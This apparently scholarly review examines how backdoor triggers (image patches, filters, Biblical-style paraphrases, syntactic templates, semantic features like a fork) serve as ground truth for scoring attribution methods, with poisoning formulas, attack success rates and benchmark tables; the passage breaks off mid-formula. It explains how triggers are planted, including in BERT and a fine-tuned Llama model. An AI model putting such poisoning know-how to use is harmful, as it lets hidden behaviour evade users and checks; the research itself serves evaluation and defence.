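# What a correct explanation must show when a backdoor trigger is a style, a sentence structure, a filter or a concept

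## Backdoor triggers and what it takes to mark an explanation against them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. For example, a backdoored classifier of film reviews may sort ordinary reviews into positive and negative about as well as a sound one, but label every review that contains a particular meaningless word as positive. Security researchers have studied such models since 2017. They worry about backdoors because most people build on data and models from strangers rather than train large models from scratch, and tests on ordinary inputs don't reveal the backdoor.

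Researchers also use backdoors to test methods for explaining machine-learning models. Whoever planted the trigger should know why the model gave the planted output, so they can check whether an explanation method finds that reason. If the trigger is a yellow square in the corner of a photograph, the explanation should point to the square. The correct explanation is much harder to specify if the trigger is a Biblical turn of phrase, a sentence structure, a photographic filter or the presence of a fork.

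The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. An attacker takes some of the training examples, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the one that he wants (the target label) and puts them back among the rest. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the training that follows as the minimisation of a sum with two parts:

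Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(x'), y_t) over the poisoned examples

Here f is the model, x a clean input with its true label y, x' an input with the trigger, and y_t the target label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. The first part trains the model to be accurate on clean inputs, and the second trains it to give y_t on poisoned ones. The second part doesn't specify the feature the attacker had in mind, so the model can lower it by using any feature that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

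Researchers measure a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the planted output. Researchers compute it on inputs whose true label is different from that output, because if the planted output is "positive", a positive review labelled positive doesn't show that the trigger worked. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) planted a rare-word trigger in the language model BERT, trained on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2). The attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was 90.88%, against 92.20% for the same model without a backdoor, a gap few users would notice.

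### Why a planted trigger helps

An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel or word of an input a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the model's output. Some methods compute the score from gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Others cover parts of the input and record how far the output falls. Different methods can give quite different maps for the same picture and model.

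With an ordinary model, nobody knows which map is right, because nobody knows what the model used. Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph of a harvester in a hay field, and a map highlights the harvester. The map looks right to a person, who knows what a harvester is. But the model may have learned to associate hay with harvesters. The correct map would then highlight the hay, and most people would mark it wrong.

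*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) reviews earlier attempts to get round this. Some researchers asked people to judge the maps or to draw boxes around the important objects, which is slow and introduces the bias just described. Others covered the highlighted pixels and measured how much accuracy the model lost. But a photograph with a hole in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the model may lose accuracy because the picture is strange. Retraining the model on pictures with holes removes that doubt but takes a lot of computing time.

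Lin and colleagues proposed planting a trigger so that the correct explanation is known in advance. They trained image classifiers to output "tench", a fish, for any picture with a yellow square stamped on it. In one example, a photograph of a harvester had the square in the bottom right corner. The model output "tench", but the attribution map highlighted the hay. Because the model was trained to respond to the square, the map looks plainly wrong, which would have been debatable without a planted trigger. They then tested seven attribution methods on 36 backdoored models and found only one that could uncover the whole trigger region.

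### The patch formula

The stamp on such a picture has a simple description:

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

The original picture is x, and the stamped one is x'. The mask M is a grid of numbers the same size as the picture, Δ is a grid that holds the pattern, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. Pixels from Δ replace the original pixels where M is 1, and the original pixels stay where M is 0. To put a white square of 20 by 20 pixels in the bottom right corner, the experimenter makes Δ white at those 400 positions and sets M to 1 there and to 0 everywhere else. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the square covers 0.8% of the 50,176 pixels.

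Making the stamp requires specifying M, so the tester already knows which positions it covers. The positions where M is 1 are the ground truth for marking an explanation, and any measure of overlap between them and the map can serve as a score. This is reasonable because x and x' are identical outside the mask. If the model gives the true label on x and the target label on x', whatever made the difference must lie inside the mask. An inserted word works in much the same way, since the experimenter knows where she put it and the rest of the sentence is unchanged.

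Both cases involve a localised trigger, one confined to a known, small part of the input. The formula also allows triggers that cover the whole input. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews twenty kinds of planted backdoor, including one that mixes a cartoon or a random pattern into the entire photograph at a strength of at most 20%. This fits the formula with M equal to a constant, such as 0.2, at every position, so the answer key is the whole picture.

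### Triggers that are not patches

An image filter can also be a trigger. Tao and colleagues give the example of Gotham, an Instagram filter that leaves a photograph with a grey cast, and of a style-transfer model that gives any photograph the bright tones of a sunrise. The sunrise style is the same for every picture, but the change to each pixel depends on the picture. The trigger is the cast of the whole photograph rather than any particular grey or golden pixel, since a grey pavement would be grey without Gotham.

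Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, introduced StyleBkd, a backdoor that uses text style transfer. Its trigger is a writing style, meaning habits of word choice and sentence construction that do not depend on what the text means. A language model rewrites each sentence in the style of, for example, the Bible, and is supposed to keep the meaning. "It's a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth" becomes "a mighty work of the lord, with a mighty work of power and truth", where one could fairly safely point to "mighty" and "lord" as signs of the style. But in another sample, "The jabs it employs are short, carefully placed and dead-center" becomes "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise", and it is hard to find anything Biblical in that. It counts as a triggered input because the language model produced it as a Bible-style rewrite. With the Bible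 as the trigger style, attack success rates were still between 90% and 98% across three language models and three tasks.

The trigger in *Hidden Killer* is a sentence structure, defined by a syntactic template. A sentence can be drawn as a tree, with the whole sentence at the top and its phrases branching off below, and the template keeps only the top two layers. "I like apples." has the very common template S(NP)(VP)(.), while the trigger template is S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.). According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025), S is the full sentence, SBAR is a subordinate clause such as one that opens with "when", NP is the noun phrase that serves as subject, and VP is the verb phrase that serves as predicate. The comma and the full stop stand for themselves. A paraphrasing model rewrites ordinary sentences to fit the trigger template.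 For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

The trigger is a sentence template that begins with a subordinate clause. No single word identifies it, because triggered sentences in the same set open with "when", "because", "as", "if" or "that". The position of the clause matters, not just its presence. One reviewer wrote that a film was an improvement on its predecessor, since it did not take itself so seriously. The recast version fits the template because it puts that clause first, with "because" in place of "since". Qi and colleagues report attack success rates between 91% and 99.9% for this trigger. It remains a standard test case. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), for example, uses the same template alongside an inserted-word trigger and a fixed phrase.

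Semantic triggers depend on content. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a benchmark in which the trigger is a fork, so any photograph containing a fork should set off the planted output. The fork may be steel or plastic, seen from above or from the side, or half hidden under a napkin, so two photographs with the trigger need not share a single patch of pixels. In text, the trigger could be the topic of beekeeping. An essay on hives and smokers might then carry the trigger without using the word "bee", while a report on a spelling bee would not carry it even though the word appears.

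### The general form of a trigger

Tao and colleagues define a trigger as any function that turns one input into another. One can write this as

x' = T(x)

where T stands for whatever the designer does to the clean input. The patch is the special case in which T(x) = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ, with one fixed M and one fixed Δ for all inputs. Most choices of T have no such M.

The patch formula cannot describe a filter that turns colour photographs grey. Suppose the filter replaces the red value r of each pixel with the average of the pixel's red, green and blue values, so that r' = (r + g + b)/3. The patch formula would give r' = (1 − m)·r + m·δ, where m and δ are two fixed numbers. No choice of m and δ makes r' depend on g, as the filter requires.

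If M and Δ can vary from picture to picture, the formula fits every trigger on images, but only by restating the pair of pictures. M is 1 wherever x and x' differ, and Δ copies the values of x'. M is then just the changed set, which is all the positions whose values differ between the clean and the triggered input. For a filter, that is nearly every position. With a patch, by contrast, the designer chose M before any picture existed. Whether the changed set is nevertheless the right answer is disputed.

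When the trigger is a paraphrase, even the set of changed words is hard to define. The sentence about the suffering child has nine words before the change and ten after it, and every word differs when the two versions are compared position by position. Yet seven of the nine original words survive. "When", "you" and "see" are new. "In" and "watching" are gone, so a map of the triggered sentence can't highlight them. The changed set therefore has ten members if we compare positions and three if we count only new words. Neither set is the template, which replacing "when" with "if" would leave intact.

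The notation fits the fork example poorly for a different reason. When the trigger is a fork in an ordinary photograph, the fork may already have been on the table when someone took the picture. In that case there is no forkless photograph x to which T was applied.

### What patch tests take for granted

Testers who use patches rely on three assumptions, which a patch makes so natural that they are easy to miss.

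One is that the mask is small. An overlap score distinguishes good maps from bad ones only if most of the picture lies outside the mask. If the mask covers the whole picture, a map that gives every pixel the same high value matches it exactly, so the match is no evidence that the map is good.

Another assumption is that the triggered input has a clean version without the trigger, and that the two line up position by position. Lin and colleagues rely on this when they copy pixels from the original photograph into the region a map highlights and check whether the model predicts the true label again. For this test to work, the pixel at row 10, column 40 has to show the same spot in both pictures.

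The final assumption is that the planted output depends on the trigger alone. Lin and colleagues state that a target label appears only when its trigger is present, and they treat the ideal map as one that highlights only the trigger area. If another feature of the input also leads the model to the target label, a map that highlights that feature may be accurate but will score lower against the answer key.

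| Trigger | Small mask | Clean counterpart, aligned by position | Output depends on the trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Yes | Yes | Needs a test |
| Inserted word | Yes | Yes, after closing the gap | Needs a test |
| Image filter or image style | No, the mask is the whole image | Yes | Needs a test |
| Biblical style | No | Counterpart, but no alignment | Needs a test |
| Syntactic template | No | Counterpart, but no alignment | Needs a test |
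| Fork in a photograph | A location, which someone has to outline | No | Needs a test |
| Topic of a text | No | No | Needs a test |

The fork occupies a definite place in the image, and *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* accordingly groups natural-feature triggers with patches as spatially localised, in contrast to style triggers, which can affect the entire image. But the fork's place changes with every photograph, and no designer wrote down M, so a person or another program has to trace the outline. One could also make a counterpart by painting the fork out, but the painter must then decide whether tablecloth, plate or hand belongs underneath, and the model may respond to the repainted area.

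The last column is the same in every row because no kind of trigger guarantees that the planted output has no other cause. The test for other causes is to train a second model on clean data only, give it the triggered inputs and count how often it still produces the target label. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) did this for several text triggers in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. On SST-2, a BERT model without a backdoor gave the target label to 8.92% of the negative sentences with an inserted word. Such a model errs on ordinary sentences at about the same rate, so the inserted word has almost no effect by itself. With the syntactic template, the rate was 25.46% for BERT and 47.59% for an older type of network. With the Biblical style, it was 79.98% for the clean BERT model and 94.70% for the backdoored one, so less than 15 points can be attributed to the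 backdoor. For hate-speech detection, the difference was only about one point (89.55% against 90.67%).

A clean model sometimes gives the target label less often to sentences with a syntactic trigger than to sentences with an inserted word. On a set of offensive tweets, the clean BERT model gave the target label to 3.76% of the sentences with the syntactic template and 8.24% of those with an inserted word. How often a clean model gives the target label to sentences with a trigger depends on the task as well as on the trigger.

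Shen and colleagues offer two reasons for the high figures. Some rewritten sentences are so unlike the training data that the model's output on them is close to a guess. By their measure, this was true of 21.1% of the SST-2 test sentences rewritten in the style of poetry. In other cases the rewriting changed the meaning, so that the target label became the correct one. An experiment in *Mind the Style of Text!* gives some support to the second reason. Annotators judged that only 49.5% of 200 restyled film-review sentences that had fooled a clean classifier still had the sentiment of the original. Because these sentences were chosen for having fooled a model, the share that kept their sentiment is probably higher among all restyled sentences, but a rewriting tool that reliably preserved meaning would not produce such a figure.

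Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the clean model's attack success rate from that of the backdoored model. The difference works well as a warning, but it may undercount the inputs on which the backdoor acts, because a sentence that would have fooled the clean model can also trigger the backdoor. The planted output on such a sentence has two causes, each sufficient on its own, so it is hard to fault an explanation for giving only one.

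Patch triggers also need to be tested on a clean model. Tao and colleagues used optimisation to search models that others had trained normally on clean data, and found patches that act like triggers although nobody planted them. One, roughly 22 by 22 pixels, made a model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 images in a standard test set to a single class. In a classifier of film reviews, the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test samples. A grey square that an experimenter picks in advance is unlikely to have such an effect by accident, but that is a guess about the particular square and model, and a run on a clean model would measure the effect.

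## The view that the changed inputs are the right answer

One view is that a correct explanation should highlight exactly the changed set, whether the trigger is a yellow square or a filter over the whole photograph. Formally, the changed set of an input x is

C(x) = {i : T(x)_i ≠ x_i}

Here i stands for a position, such as a pixel or a word, and T is the function that adds the trigger.

For a patch, the changed set is the same as the mask in most pictures. Under the patch formula, stamping changes the value at pixel i by M_i·(Δ_i − x_i). Outside the mask, M_i is 0, so nothing changes. Inside it, the value changes unless the photograph already had the patch's colour at that pixel. A white square stamped on a picture of snow may therefore leave some pixels in the mask unchanged.

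### Why one might accept it

The designer of a trigger knows exactly what she altered. A program can find the changed pixels by subtracting the original picture from the altered one, and anyone who repeats the subtraction will get the same pixels. Nobody has to decide whether, for example, a fork's shadow is part of the fork.

The main argument for this view is also used for patch triggers. Because x and T(x) differ only on the changed set, any difference in output must be caused by a difference in that set. In the photograph of the harvester, the hay is the same with and without the yellow square, so the hay alone can't explain why the output changed. The argument assumes only that the model always gives the same output for the same input, so it applies to the Gotham filter as well as to the yellow square.

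However, this argument only shows that the cause is somewhere in the changed set, not that every position in the set contributed. It also concerns the difference between two outputs, while most attribution methods receive only the triggered input and explain the output for that input. Suppose a model responds to the yellow square only when the background is a field. The hay then helps to produce "tench", although it was there before the square was added. A full explanation of the output should therefore mention the hay, even though an explanation of the change can leave it out.

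### Drawing a box round the highlighted region

Lin and colleagues based their test on the changed set of a stamped picture. They used 36 backdoored versions of three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. ImageNet is a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Half of the models have a single target label, and their trigger is a grey-scale square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, placed in the bottom right corner or at random. The other half have eight target labels each, with triggers that differ in colour, shape or texture.

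For each model, they took 100 test photographs, added the trigger and ran seven attribution methods. Four of the methods use gradients. Backpropagation scores each pixel by its gradient, and guided backpropagation drops the negative gradients to get a cleaner map. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from one of the last layers, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation map. The other three alter the picture. Occlusion slides a window over it, feature ablation perturbs fixed groups of pixels, and LIME covers parts of the picture and fits a simple linear model to the results.

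The tester needs a way to turn each attribution map into a region before comparing it with the trigger. Lin and colleagues ran a standard edge-detection algorithm on each map and drew the smallest rectangle that enclosed all the edges. If B is the box around the true trigger and B' the box from the map, the first score is intersection over union:

IOU = area(B ∩ B') / area(B ∪ B')

It is 1 if the boxes match and 0 if they don't touch. For the other two scores, the tester copies the pixels of the original photograph into B', which gives a repaired picture x̂:

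Recovering rate = share of repaired pictures for which f(x̂) = y

Recovering difference = average of ‖x − x̂‖₀ / ‖x‖₀

The symbol ‖·‖₀ means the number of nonzero entries. The recovering difference is therefore the share of the picture that still differs from the original after the repair, and a low value is good.

IOU can be the same for a box that is too small and one that is too large. A 10-by-10 box inside a 20-by-20 trigger has an IOU of 0.25, and so does a 40-by-40 box around it. The small box leaves three quarters of the trigger in place, while the large one removes all of it, so their recovering rates will probably differ. But the recovery scores can't replace IOU, because a box around the whole picture would restore the original exactly.

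The results for VGG-16 with the trigger in the corner were as follows.

| Method | IOU, 20×20 | IOU, 60×60 | Recovering rate, 20×20 | Recovering rate, 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
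| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Every method recovered fewer pictures with the large patch than with the small one, including occlusion, which had a better IOU on the large patch. This is possible because the large patch has nine times the area. A box wholly inside it with an IOU of 0.54 would leave about 1,650 trigger pixels untouched, more than four complete small patches.

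Of the seven methods, Lin and colleagues credit only LIME with uncovering the whole trigger. It had the best recovering rate in 8 of the 18 single-target models and 14 of the 18 others. But its average IOU ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 depending on the model, and for triggers that differed in shape it never exceeded 0.18, even where LIME recovered every picture. So LIME's boxes usually contained the trigger, but often a lot else too. Grad-CAM did the same on one ResNet-50 model, with a recovering rate of 1.00 and an IOU of 0.16. If the trigger is wholly inside the box, an IOU of 0.16 means the box is about six times as large as the trigger.

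I put less weight on their finding that the recovering difference rises with the size of the trigger. They take this as a sign that attribution methods are bad at detecting large triggers, but the score would rise even if the methods were equally good at detecting small and large ones. A method that misses half of a 20-by-20 patch leaves about 0.4% of a 224-by-224 picture unrepaired, while one that misses half of a 60-by-60 patch leaves about 3.6%.

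They also describe an AlexNet model that still gave the planted output when the box covered almost all of a small trigger, which they attribute to the few trigger pixels left outside the box. If that is right, the model needed only a small part of the changed set, at least on that picture. A map that highlighted only that part would have been accurate but would have had a very low IOU.

### Swapping one pixel at a time

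Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, make two complaints about this test. Comparing whole regions is too crude to register small differences between maps, and nothing guarantees that the trigger alone changed the prediction. Their own benchmark, BackX, is meant to satisfy four criteria:

- Functional mapping invariance: the tester must not alter the model, for example by retraining it.
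- Input distribution invariance: the test inputs must resemble the data on which the model was trained.
- Attribution verifiability: there must be a ground truth against which to check the map.
- Metric sensitivity: the score must change when the map changes.

The BackX paper gives each benchmark it compares up to one point per criterion, and BackX scores highest with 3.5. The paper doesn't claim that BackX satisfies input distribution invariance perfectly, because a partly repaired picture is still slightly odd.

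BackX has no bounding boxes. The tester ranks the pixels by their attribution scores, takes the top k% and replaces them with the corresponding pixels of the clean picture:

x̂ = x'·(1 − S) + x·S

S is 1 for the top-ranked pixels and 0 for all others. The tester can then compute the attack success rate on the repaired pictures. With a good map, this rate should fall quickly as k increases.

The location score is trigger recall, the share of the trigger mask S* that the top-ranked pixels cover:

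Trigger recall = |S ∩ S*| / |S*|

If k equals the trigger's share of the picture, S and S* have the same number of pixels, so the recall also equals the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the trigger.

Another score, the fractional logit change, measures how far the swap undoes the effect of the trigger. A logit is the raw number that a classifier gives each label before it turns these numbers into probabilities. Write f_t for the logit of the target label and f_y for that of the true label. Yang and colleagues compute two fractions:

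a = (f_t(x̂) − f_t(x)) / (f_t(x') − f_t(x))

b = (f_y(x̂) − f_y(x')) / (f_y(x) − f_y(x'))

The fraction a is the part of the target label's logit increase that remains after the swap, and b is the part of the true label's logit drop that the swap reverses. The score is the average of b² + (1 − a)², which is 0 if the swap has no effect and 2 if it restores the original outputs. Suppose the trigger raises the target logit from 2 to 12 and lowers the true logit from 10 to 3, and the swap then brings the target logit to 4 and the true logit to 8. Then a is 0.2, b is about 0.71, and the score is about 1.15. The score includes both labels because an attribution method that works like an adversarial attack might find pixels that lower the target logit without restoring the true one. Because squaring removes the sign, a swap that pushed the true logit even lower would also raise the score.

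The main trigger is a watermark from an attack called Blend. A pixel under the watermark becomes α·v + (1 − α)·x, where v is the watermark's value and α its visibility. This is the patch formula with M equal to α inside the watermark. With α at 0.5, the backdoored model gave the target label to all triggered pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and to 99.8% of those in ImageNet. A model without the backdoor gave it to 0.8% of the triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and practically none of the ImageNet ones. This comparison is the clean-model test that the assumption about other causes requires, and Yang and colleagues' trigger passed it. The test doesn't show whether the backdoored model uses the whole watermark or only a piece of it.

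Yang and colleagues compared nine attribution methods. In general, methods based on gradients at single pixels and integration-based methods both did better than Grad-CAM and a similar method, FullGrad. Integration-based methods add up gradients along a path from a reference, often a black picture, to the actual picture. The gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and the integration-based methods did best on a set of traffic signs, though the integration-based methods were more consistent across datasets. All nine were better at lowering the target label than at restoring the true one. They left out LIME and occlusion because they consider methods that perturb the picture unreliable and slow. Guided Grad-CAM beat plain Grad-CAM, as it did in Lin and colleagues' test, and this is the only result that can be compared between the two.

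The scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the model. Gradient methods did better when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions, and Grad-CAM did better when they used it to explain probabilities rather than logits. A tester who used one setting for all nine methods could get a different ranking.

### An invisible trigger without a mask

BackX has a second trigger, ISSBA, which a neural network generates separately for each picture and which people can't see. Yang and colleagues don't define a mask for it in the main text or the appendices. They define S* for the watermark, and they report trigger recall only for Blend. They evaluate ISSBA by the attack success rate after the swap and by the changes in logits and probabilities. These measures require the clean picture but no mask.

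They could have used the changed set by subtracting the clean picture from the triggered one. This would have produced a mask for every picture, and the argument that the cause lies somewhere inside it would have held. But under the definition, a pixel counts as changed whether it shifts by one brightness level in 256 or from black to white. If the network alters most pixels by tiny amounts, the mask covers most of the picture. The tester could leave out very small changes, but she would have to choose a threshold, and the answer key would depend on her judgement.

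Recovery scores also can't show which attribution methods are good when the trigger is too easy to remove. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of the ISSBA test because the trigger was weak on large pictures and random attributions could easily undo it. If swapping random pixels removes the backdoor, an attribution map that contains no information about the model will score well.

### A broad and a strict form

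The view has a broad form, in which the changed inputs are the right answer for every trigger, and a strict form, in which they are the right answer only for localised triggers.

The broad form applies the causal argument to every kind of trigger, since the argument doesn't depend on the kind. Its difficulties are mostly practical. There is no agreed way to say which positions a paraphrase changed. The pixels changed by a filter can be identified, but swapping some of them back produces strange pictures. If the tester replaces a tenth of the pixels of a Gotham-filtered photograph with the originals, she gets a grey picture with specks of colour, which resembles neither ordinary photographs nor Gotham ones. Yang and colleagues defend their swap by arguing that the repaired picture is at least as close to the clean one as the triggered picture was, which is also true of the speckled photograph.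 Their argument also requires the trigger to be a smaller change than those a normal model would tolerate, and a strong filter may not be.

A defender of the broad form can sometimes get a smaller changed set by describing the input differently. In one of the two studies in *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) planted a lightness change over entire photographs. Such a change can affect every red, green and blue value in a picture. They instead described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much of the importance went to the lightness channel. This description confines the change to one of three channels, and that channel's name describes the change. But choosing it required knowing that the trigger was about lightness, and it is far from clear what the channels would be for Biblical style.

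The strict form of this view avoids these problems by ruling out location scores for triggers that aren't localised, since the changed set is not a suitable answer key for them. The designers of the tests above seem to accept this in practice, although they don't state it as a rule. Lin and colleagues vary the colour, shape, size, texture and place of their triggers, but all of them are stamps. Yang and colleagues confine Blend to a watermark and report trigger recall for nothing else. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* includes style triggers and forks in its benchmark but tests attribution maps only on patches. The strict form is easy to defend, but it leaves open what a correct explanation would be for a style or a template.

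### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly use the strict form. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with one fixed token whenever a certain word appears in the prompt. The answer key is a mask on that word, and the score is essentially the share of the attribution that falls on it. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that take both images and text. Its planted image features are a 3-by-3 marker in the corner of a handwritten digit and a hospital marker on medical images. These are shortcuts rather than backdoors, but the localisation score is IOU, as in 2020.

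Other tests don't use locations. Training-data attribution tries to find the training examples that caused an output, and the answer key is the list of examples that the experimenter poisoned. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses such a list for a model with 50 poisoned pictures in each of ten classes, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses one for fine-tuned language models. The experimenter has this list whatever the trigger is, so the same method would work for a Biblical style, but the triggers in these papers are a 3-by-3 patch and a single token at the start of the prompt. A list of poisoned examples also shows only which examples the model learned the behaviour from, so someone still has to work out what they have in common.

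Tests of backdoor detection allow more kinds of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports results on seven attacks, including a blended pattern, a wave-like signal and a slight warping of the picture. The detector only has to decide whether each input carries a trigger, so the answer key is a list of yeses and noes. The detector may get these right without anyone learning what the trigger was.

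### What a location score depends on

Even for a localised trigger, a map can get a high location score for the wrong reason. Clark and colleagues trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. It appeared on half of each in the second condition and on none in the third. Models trained under the first condition used the clue, since their score fell from 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

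They then put the watermark on test pictures and divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of model, including those trained without it. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps also looked a lot like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model.

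A yellow square in the corner of a photograph has sharp edges too. A map may highlight it because the model responds to it or because the method tends to highlight edges. The obvious control is to run the same method on a clean model and check whether the map still highlights the square.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes classifiers of horses and zebras trained with different shares of watermarked pictures. Every test picture had the watermark, so its edges were always present. Yet the watermark's average rank among twelve parts of the picture moved from about 2.3 to about 1.5 as the share of watermarked training pictures rose beyond 25%, so the maps reflected what the model had learned, at least to some extent. Yang and colleagues found that more visible triggers were no easier to locate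 than faint ones, which would also be unexpected if only visual prominence mattered. I suspect the answer depends on the attribution method and on how the score treats the rest of the picture, but these experiments differ too much to settle it.

A low score is ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues tested five attribution methods on two versions of their language model, having trained the second to respond more reliably to the trigger word. On the first version, no method put more than 8% of the attribution on the trigger word. On the second, feature ablation put all of it there, and Shapley value sampling put 67%. The five methods ranked the same both times, which suggests that the test picks up differences between them. But the answer key was also the same both times, so the scores of 8% and 100% can't both measure how good feature ablation is. Perhaps other words in the prompt influenced the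 first model, and the answer key left them out.

Lee and colleagues recognise the problem in their experiments on tables of numbers, where they compare trained networks with networks whose weights they set by hand, so that they know how the output depends on each input. In one task, the weight of one feature depends on the value of another. For this task, the method Integrated Gradients had no error on the handmade network and an error of 0.084 on the trained one. They say they expect higher errors on trained networks because these may not match the ground truth exactly. The same applies to the changed set. Subtracting x from x' shows what the designer did to the input, but not what a trained model does with the altered positions.

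The changed set may also be too small. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a language model with a backdoor that works only on certain prompts. The model gave the planted response to 80.9% of these prompts when they contained the trigger. It behaved correctly about 94% of the time both on other prompts with the trigger and on the first kind of prompt without it. One method looked for the responsible training examples by finding inputs with similar internal representations. It selected harmless examples containing the trigger more often than random selection did (0.212 against 0.102).

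Subtracting the clean prompt from the triggered one leaves only the trigger. The trigger explains why the response changed, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. But someone who knew only about the trigger would expect the model to misbehave on the other prompts too, and it usually doesn't.

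## The view that the right answer is whatever the model responds to

An explanation of an output is a claim about the model that produced it. On a rival view, the claim is correct if it names the features the model responds to, regardless of what the trigger's designer changed or intended. Her intention is then only a hypothesis about what the model learned. It is usually a good hypothesis, since she chose the poisoned examples, but the model may have learned to distinguish them from the clean ones by a different feature.

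Suppose a designer stamps a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on her poisoned pictures, and the model learns to respond only to the three pixels in the top row. A map that highlights those three pixels shows exactly what the model responds to. But if the tester compares the map's nine highest-scoring pixels with the square, and six of the nine lie outside it, the two sets share three of fifteen pixels and the IOU is 0.2. A map that highlights the whole square gets a perfect 1, even though the model doesn't respond to six of its nine pixels.

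### Other patterns that set off the backdoor

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, examined the assumption that only the trigger from the training data sets off a backdoor. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic-sign images, with a small white pattern stamped on 5% of the training images.

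Ya and colleagues first changed how Lin and colleagues score a map. They ignore the sign of the gradients for every gradient method, whereas Lin and colleagues did so only for some. Instead of taking all pixels above a threshold, they take the M highest-scoring pixels, where M is the number of pixels in the trigger, and compare them directly with the trigger without drawing a box around them. When the trigger was a white square in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, these changes raised LIME's IOU on the same backdoored model from 0.002, the lowest of the seven methods, to 0.979, the highest. Ya and colleagues think the threshold mattered most.

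Ya and colleagues then generated 1,000 patterns with Neural Cleanse, a method that searches a model for small patterns that push any picture towards a given label. Many of the patterns lay far from the original square but had a lower loss, so they produced the planted output more strongly than the trigger did. Ya and colleagues call this trigger generalisation. When they rescored the attribution methods using three of the generated patterns as triggers, most scores fell.

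| Method | Original square | Three synthesised patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.212 | 0.144, 0.128, 0.007 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.037 |
| Occlusion | 0.885 | 0.545, 0.346, 0.064 |
| Feature ablation | 0.494 | 0.554, 0.285, 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.979 | 0.198, 0.310, 0.070 |

These are IOU scores on CIFAR-10 under the revised procedure. On the traffic signs, LIME's average rank worsened from 1.25 to 3, and feature ablation ranked first. Ya and colleagues conclude that tests with ordinary backdoors are unreliable because how a method is judged depends on which working trigger the tester uses.

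The scores don't show which verdict is right, though. Explanations of a synthesised pattern are scored against the mask that the search produced, and the model may use only part of that mask, just as it may use only part of the square. LIME's score may also have fallen for a more mundane reason. LIME scores whole parts of a picture, and a plain white square may well form one part, in which case LIME would highlight all nine pixels even if the model used only three. LIME would not have this advantage with a more scattered pattern.

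Some of the patterns may be unrelated to the backdoor. Ya and colleagues concede that they don't distinguish triggers from universal adversarial perturbations, patterns like those Tao and colleagues found in normally trained models. Running the same search on a clean model would show how many of the 1,000 patterns work because of the poisoned data.

The right answer also depends on whether the explanation is about one picture or about the model in general. A picture with the original square doesn't contain the synthesised patterns, so they can't be the reason for its output. An explanation of that output should show whether the model uses all nine pixels of the square. Someone who wants to know when the model will misbehave also needs to know about the other patterns, because "it outputs the target label when there is a white square in the corner" is true but leaves out most of the cases.

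### Training a model to respond to one trigger only

Ya and colleagues' remedy is to train a backdoored model that responds to the original trigger and to little else. They call it a generalisation-limited backdoor watermark. In simplified form, the training minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ₃·L(f(x'), y_t) + λ₄·L(f(x''), y)

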